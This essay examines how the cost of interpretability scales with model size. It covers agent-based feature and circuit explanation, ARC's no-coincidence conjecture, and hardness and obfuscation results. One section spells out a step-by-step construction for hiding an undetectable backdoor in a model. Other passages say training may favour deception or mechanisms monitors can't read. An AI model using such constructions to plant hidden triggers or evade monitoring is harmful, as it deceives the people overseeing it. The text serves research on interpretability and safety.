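Describing features one at a time is already cheap. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) puts the cost at about $0.0235 per feature when one language model writes a description and another tests it. Testing uses about six times as many tokens as writing the description. At that price, describing all 16 million features of OpenAI's largest autoencoder would cost about $380,000.

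Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that proposes a description, tests it on new text and revises it. Running the agent costs about $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as writing a single description with the same setup. They project a cost of less than $0.13 per feature with frontier models. At least one revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

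Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the agent could produce up to four revisions and won if any of them ranked first. If four revisions and the original were all equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. So it isn't clear how much the extra computation improves quality, which we would need to know to draw a cost curve.

Describing a feature also falls far short of explaining a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 84 small transformers with known circuits and asked them to explain each component. The best agent chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of components, while always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 44%. Its written descriptions scored 0.58 out of 1. An agent using Claude Sonnet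 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components on a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers.

The agents' main weakness was validation. The stronger ones usually formed sensible hypotheses but failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty. How well agents validate their work could determine how fast explanation cost grows with circuit size. Suppose an agent explains each component correctly 80% of the time. If it can recognize its mistakes, it can retry each component until it succeeds, and the cost of a correct explanation grows in proportion to the number of components. If it can only check the finished explanation as a whole, it gets a ten-component circuit entirely right 11% of the time and a 150-component circuit, like the one for the princess sentence, practically never, so the cost grows exponentially.

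An agent that recalls a famous circuit from memory, as GPT-5 did in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, does very little work to explain it. This can make the agent look more efficient than it is, and it doesn't show how much work the agent would need for circuits nobody has explained.

### How a curve can mislead

Measured explanation cost will grow too slowly with model size if the explanations get worse as models grow. Suppose the resources needed to explain a model to a fixed standard grow as its size to the power 2.5, and tolerating twice the error cuts them to a tenth. If researchers let the error double each time the model becomes ten times larger, they will measure an exponent of 1.5, and an impractical method would appear practical. A standard can also slip while its stated threshold stays fixed. For example, preserving 98% of a model's performance relative to zeroed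 activations becomes less demanding as models improve, because the missing 2% contains more of what distinguishes a better model from a worse one.

A fixed task can also become a smaller part of what the model does as models grow. Even a 160-million-parameter Pythia can make verbs agree with subjects. In a trillion-parameter model, this skill would be a tiny share of what the network does, so explaining it at every size would measure how hard it is to find a small mechanism in an ever larger network. If the explanation cost of each capability grows as N^1.5, where N is model size, and the number of capabilities grows in proportion to N, the total explanation cost grows as N^2.5. One remedy is to make the task harder as the models grow. Another is to require each explanation to account for the same share of the model's total improvement over a simple baseline, such as predicting words by their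 frequency.

A trend fitted to two points can't be checked against the data, because a line always fits two points perfectly, but such fits are tempting because so few large models have been studied in detail. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads, and Lieberum and colleagues found 45 important components in a model about 600 times larger. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.09, which would mean that the number of components to explain barely grows with model size. But the studies used different tasks and different rules for including a component. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* provides a similar pair. An average prompt activates 4,188 features in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B, and describing them all would cost about $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma. The implied exponent is about 0.3, but the models come from different families, and the number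 of active features depends partly on how researchers trained the tool that extracts them.

Finally, a trend can break. Gao and colleagues note that their formula for training data "must break at some point", since each new feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. The models themselves can also cause a break. For example, a curve fitted to Chinchilla models of up to 7 billion parameters would have missed the mechanism for choosing answer letters. Researchers can reveal a break within the range they can test by predicting a held-out model's cost, but nothing rules out a break beyond that range.

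### The curve nobody has drawn

No published curve seems to show how the total work needed to derive a bound or mechanistic estimate of fixed accuracy grows with the size of a trained network. Existing curves show the number of components, reconstruction error or the quality of an interface. ARC's measurements on random networks do compare accuracy with computation at several widths and depths, but those networks have no learned behavior to explain.

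A first version could use small networks instead of language models. Doubling the 16 hidden neurons of ARC's 432-parameter network six times, to 1,024, would give seven networks of the same design, the largest with about a million parameters. Researchers would increase the training data in proportion to size, so that the threshold of 2 applied. They would train several copies of each network from different seeds and use an automatic method to estimate each copy's accuracy to within one percentage point. The computation they measured would include all the computation used to find the explanation. A second series should make the task harder as the networks grow, for example by lengthening the sequences, because the larger networks would otherwise have far more neurons than they need.

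This curve has no data points yet. ARC's analyses of the 10- and 32-parameter networks can't provide the first one, because those networks take fewer numbers as input and people did most of the analysis.

Suppose the curve existed and the confidence interval for its exponent lay entirely below 2. If explanation costs at the smallest size were also not too far above training costs, I would consider this result about five times as likely if proof-grade interpretability will eventually work as if it won't. That would raise a 10% estimate of eventual success to about 36%. An interval entirely above 2.5 would count against the method that produced it, and somewhat less against the program, since another method might have a lower exponent. If several quite different methods all had exponents that high, the 10% estimate should fall to 2% or 3%.

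## Theorems that could settle the question in principle

Measurements of how the effort of interpretability grows with model size cover only the sizes researchers have tested, and the trend may change just beyond them. A theorem can cover every size. It could show that all networks of a certain kind have short explanations, or that some have no short explanation for any future method to find. But theorems need exact definitions, and the objects mathematicians can define exactly are much more regular than a trained language model.

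### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. In 2025, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center turned this idea into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from small logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

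A random circuit should almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and if the outputs behave like random strings, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros too. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a million inputs should break the rule, and the chance that none does is about one in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. At n = 20 there are at most about 10^70,000 such circuits, so we wouldn't expect any to have the property by chance. Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, do have it, but for an obvious reason.

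The conjecture is that a checking algorithm V exists which reads a circuit and a string of advice, takes time at most polynomial in the circuit's size (bounded by a fixed power of it), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice is meant to point out structure that could give the circuit its property, but V doesn't have to prove that the property holds. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Such a circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and the unchanged bits may be the only evidence V has, so it will probably also accept many that lack the property. This is allowed because circuits of this kind are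 a tiny share of random ones.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate can confirm a "yes", and coNP contains those for which one can confirm a "no". A single input can show that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that a circuit has it means ruling out every input. Neyman's argument uses a circuit that splits its input into three parts, x, y and z. The circuit leaves z unchanged if a given logical formula is true of x, and otherwise flips every bit of z. It has property P exactly when no x satisfies the formula, so a perfect V would provide a short certificate of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula.

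### What a proof or a refutation would mean

A proof would show that a very surprising behavior always leaves structure that a computer could check if given the right advice. But it wouldn't show how to find that advice, and a polynomial-time check could still be too slow to use. Since Christiano mainly doubts whether we can find explanations, not whether they exist, I would raise a 10% estimate for the whole program only to about 12%.

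A refutation would be more damaging. Neyman writes that it might cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction, unless the conjecture failed because of a flaw in its wording. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, would take a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect to find them inside AI models. This seems too strong, because the first condition covers every circuit with property P, so a few peculiar circuits at each size could make the conjecture false even if nearly all the others had short explanations.

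Neither a proof nor a refutation of the conjecture is likely soon. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. The paper's author still leans toward thinking the conjecture false. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A refutation that relied on a widely accepted cryptographic assumption seems more realistic and would be nearly as persuasive.

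One reader argued that nobody could refute the conjecture by exhibiting a family of counterexamples, because a proof that every circuit in the family had property P could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that this argument rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might still show that every checker misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

The same post by the sceptical author shows that the 99% is less arbitrary than it looks. Under an extra assumption, one can combine checkers to reduce the share of circuits without property P that pass. If each round halved that share, ten rounds would cut it from 1% to about 0.001%. But the running time could grow enormously. If each round doubled the exponent in the bound on running time, ten rounds would multiply the exponent by 1,024.

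### Evidence from simpler cases

ARC first tried the idea on triangles in random graphs, according to a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Suppose a graph has three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1%. The graph should have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so tens of millions would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that, for large enough graphs, there is always a short piece of advice that lets a checker detect such an excess in linear time, which is not enough time to count the triangles directly. Others extended the result to polygons with more sides. ARC concluded that these problems were too simple to test the principle.

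Neyman also reports experiments on small reversible circuits. Those with property P had it for obvious structural reasons. This is only weak support because, as he acknowledges, large circuits might be different.

Critics object that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that verifies them. For instance, a simple program might stop after exactly 100 steps for no particular reason. Hilton answers that the principle doesn't apply to ordinary luck. There are 1,024 ten-bit statements, so if each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true by accident. The principle requires a reason only when a coincidence is too unlikely to be expected among all the statements of its length, which is why ARC chose a property that no circuit should have by chance. This reply answers the objection about ordinary programs but doesn't establish that the rarer coincidences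 always have reasons.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks with random weights. In their version, the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This is surprising only if different inputs have nearly independent outputs, which they don't in ordinary ReLU networks. In a very wide network, the correlation between two unrelated inputs is about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and after many layers almost all inputs look alike.

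Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations fade with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its output averages zero for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. ReLU meets this condition if 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, is subtracted from every neuron's output. A small correlation then shrinks by about a quarter at each layer. The proof requires conditions on the starting weights and relies on an approximation for wide networks. For most activation functions, the width must also grow exponentially with depth. The result gives good reason to propose the neural-network version of the conjecture, but Dunbar and Aaronson don't prove that version, which covers only untrained networks.

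### Random recurrent networks and Turing machines

ARC's matching sampling principle would be more useful than the no-coincidence conjecture, because it requires accurate numerical estimates rather than a decision to accept or reject. ARC thinks establishing the principle for random recurrent networks might be major progress toward the general case.

Recurrent networks are harder to analyze because they reuse their weights, whereas ARC's theorem for wide random networks assumes fresh random weights in each layer. Reuse matters even with one weight. If a network multiplies its input by two independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the average result over many networks is zero. If it multiplies by the same random number twice, the average result equals the input, because the square of that number averages 1. Over hundreds of steps, such dependencies can build patterns that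 are far less likely with fresh weights. Recurrent networks are also Turing-complete, so they can carry out any computation given enough precision and time, and a random one could contain a small working program.

ARC considers all Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer, but stops each one after a million steps to bound its running time. It wants a single estimator that can match sampling on any of these machines, given advice about that machine. Any neural-network design can be written as such a machine plus a fixed amount of extra code, so ARC argues that solving this case would establish the principle for every design.

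A variant that looks harder gives the estimator random machines and no advice. The estimator must be accurate on average over machines, and more accurate as it gets more time. If one machine in a million has some intricate structure, the estimator can ignore it while its budget is a few thousand runs. With a budget of billions of runs, a large error on that machine would make the average error too large. The estimator would therefore have to find increasingly elaborate structure without advice.

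One approach is to use compression as the advice. ARC hopes that any structure that makes a simple estimator inaccurate would also allow a shorter program to rebuild the machine quickly, and that program would be the advice. If no shorter program existed, a method designed for random machines should work without advice. ARC doesn't know whether one could find the shorter program during training. A solution for random recurrent networks might be three times as likely if proof-grade interpretability will eventually work than if it won't, in which case finding one would raise a 10% estimate that it will work to 25%.

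### What hardness results rule out

We can already prove some limits under standard assumptions. If a network's inputs are 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron can compute "x and y" as max(x + y − 1, 0). "Not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − max(1 − x − y, 0). A network with about one neuron per logical operation can therefore evaluate any formula, and proving that it never outputs 1 means proving that no input satisfies the formula. Unless NP = coNP, no proof system has short proofs for all true claims of this kind. The difficulty remains when inputs can also fall between 0 and 1, because a few extra neurons can penalize those values.

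This result concerns exact claims about every input to the worst possible network. Sampling can still estimate the same network's average output to within about half a percentage point from 10,000 runs. Detecting extremely rare outputs is still hard. If a formula has 100 variables, its network outputs 1 either never or with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a method that could always tell which would decide whether the formula has a solution. The hardness of verification therefore counts against a general method for strict proofs, but not against a method that only has to match the accuracy of sampling.

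Finding the smallest circuit is hard for a different reason. Suppose a network has 100 neurons and answers each of 1,000 prompts correctly as long as at least one neuron from that prompt's own list stays on. The smallest faithful circuit is then the smallest set of neurons that includes at least one from every list. Finding that set is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard in general. A greedy search finds a set at most eight times the size of the smallest, and in the worst case no efficient method can do much better unless P = NP. But a proof or an estimate doesn't need the smallest circuit, so this matters more to people who want tidy explanations than to ARC.

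Explanations also need not be unique, and backup mechanisms are only one reason. An attention head's scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product, so experiments on the scores can't distinguish between those pairs. This doesn't undermine a proof, because a bound remains valid even if another explanation would also have led to it. Non-uniqueness does matter when two explanations agree on the inputs tested but differ on others, as "tells the truth" and "tells the truth in training" do.

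### Networks built to resist explanation

Cryptography offers a stronger reason for pessimism. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behavior, so that if two equally long programs behave identically, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one it started from. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist. Dunbar and Aaronson cite Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) and Christiano and colleagues (2025) for the result that it is possible, in the worst case, to obfuscate arbitrary AI models.

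A standard construction shows how an obfuscator could hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave:

1. The attacker takes a generator that turns a 100-bit secret into 200 random-looking bits.
2. The attacker adds a check to a harmless program, which then misbehaves if the input contains a secret that generates a particular 200-bit string.
3. If that string is truly random, almost certainly no secret generates it. The check never fires, so the program behaves exactly like the harmless one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
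4. If the attacker instead generates the string from a real secret, the backdoor works. But nobody can tell this string from a random one, so nobody can tell the program from the harmless one either.

Inspecting the finished program therefore can't reliably reveal the backdoor.

The obfuscated program still has a short explanation. The attacker could hand over the secret, the original program and the random choices used to obfuscate it, and anyone could check them by repeating the obfuscation. Obfuscation rules out a general method for finding explanations from finished weights, but it doesn't show that no explanation exists. ARC accepts that analyzing obfuscated weights would be hopeless in the worst case. In this example, its plan to monitor training would mean watching the attacker choose the secret.

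### From the worst case to trained networks

In each of these constructions, someone chose the formula, the lists or the trigger to make the problem hard, and none of them came from ordinary training. Worst-case hardness often doesn't predict how hard everyday cases are. For example, software routinely solves logical formulas from industry with huge numbers of variables. Training also leaves a record of how each weight reached its value, which the analyst in the worst-case theorems doesn't have.

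But training doesn't guarantee a network that is easy to analyze either. Cryptographers rely on problems that are hard on average, so difficult cases need not be rare. ARC distrusts samples because gradient descent optimizes a model to look good and possibly to deceive its developers. The same pressure could favor mechanisms that a monitor can't read. Anyone who downloads a model without its training history has only the finished weights, as in the obfuscation theorem.

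A complete record may also explain too little. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, but using that short description means repeating the training. ARC tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. The ARC researcher who describes this idea concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

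Theorems about circuits also leave out facts that a model learns about the world. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi gives the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". Nothing inside the network explains why that name is right. He worried that if ARC accepted such facts without explanation, it might have to accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" in the same way. According to a 2026 reply from someone at ARC, it now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source. ARC expects to prefer simple facts, which would count against accepting that a model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model. Chess programs are therefore a clean test. For language models, ARC plans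 to separate the facts it must explain from those it can accept, but no theorem supports that separation yet.

A theorem about training would therefore be more informative than another worst-case result. A positive theorem might prove the "train and explain" version of ARC's principle for some natural task, with gradient descent updating every layer. A negative theorem might show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that ordinary training on a natural task produces networks whose average behavior no efficient mechanistic method can estimate as well as sampling does, even with the full training record. That would contradict the "train and explain" version, and ARC couldn't object that the networks had been deliberately built to be obscure.
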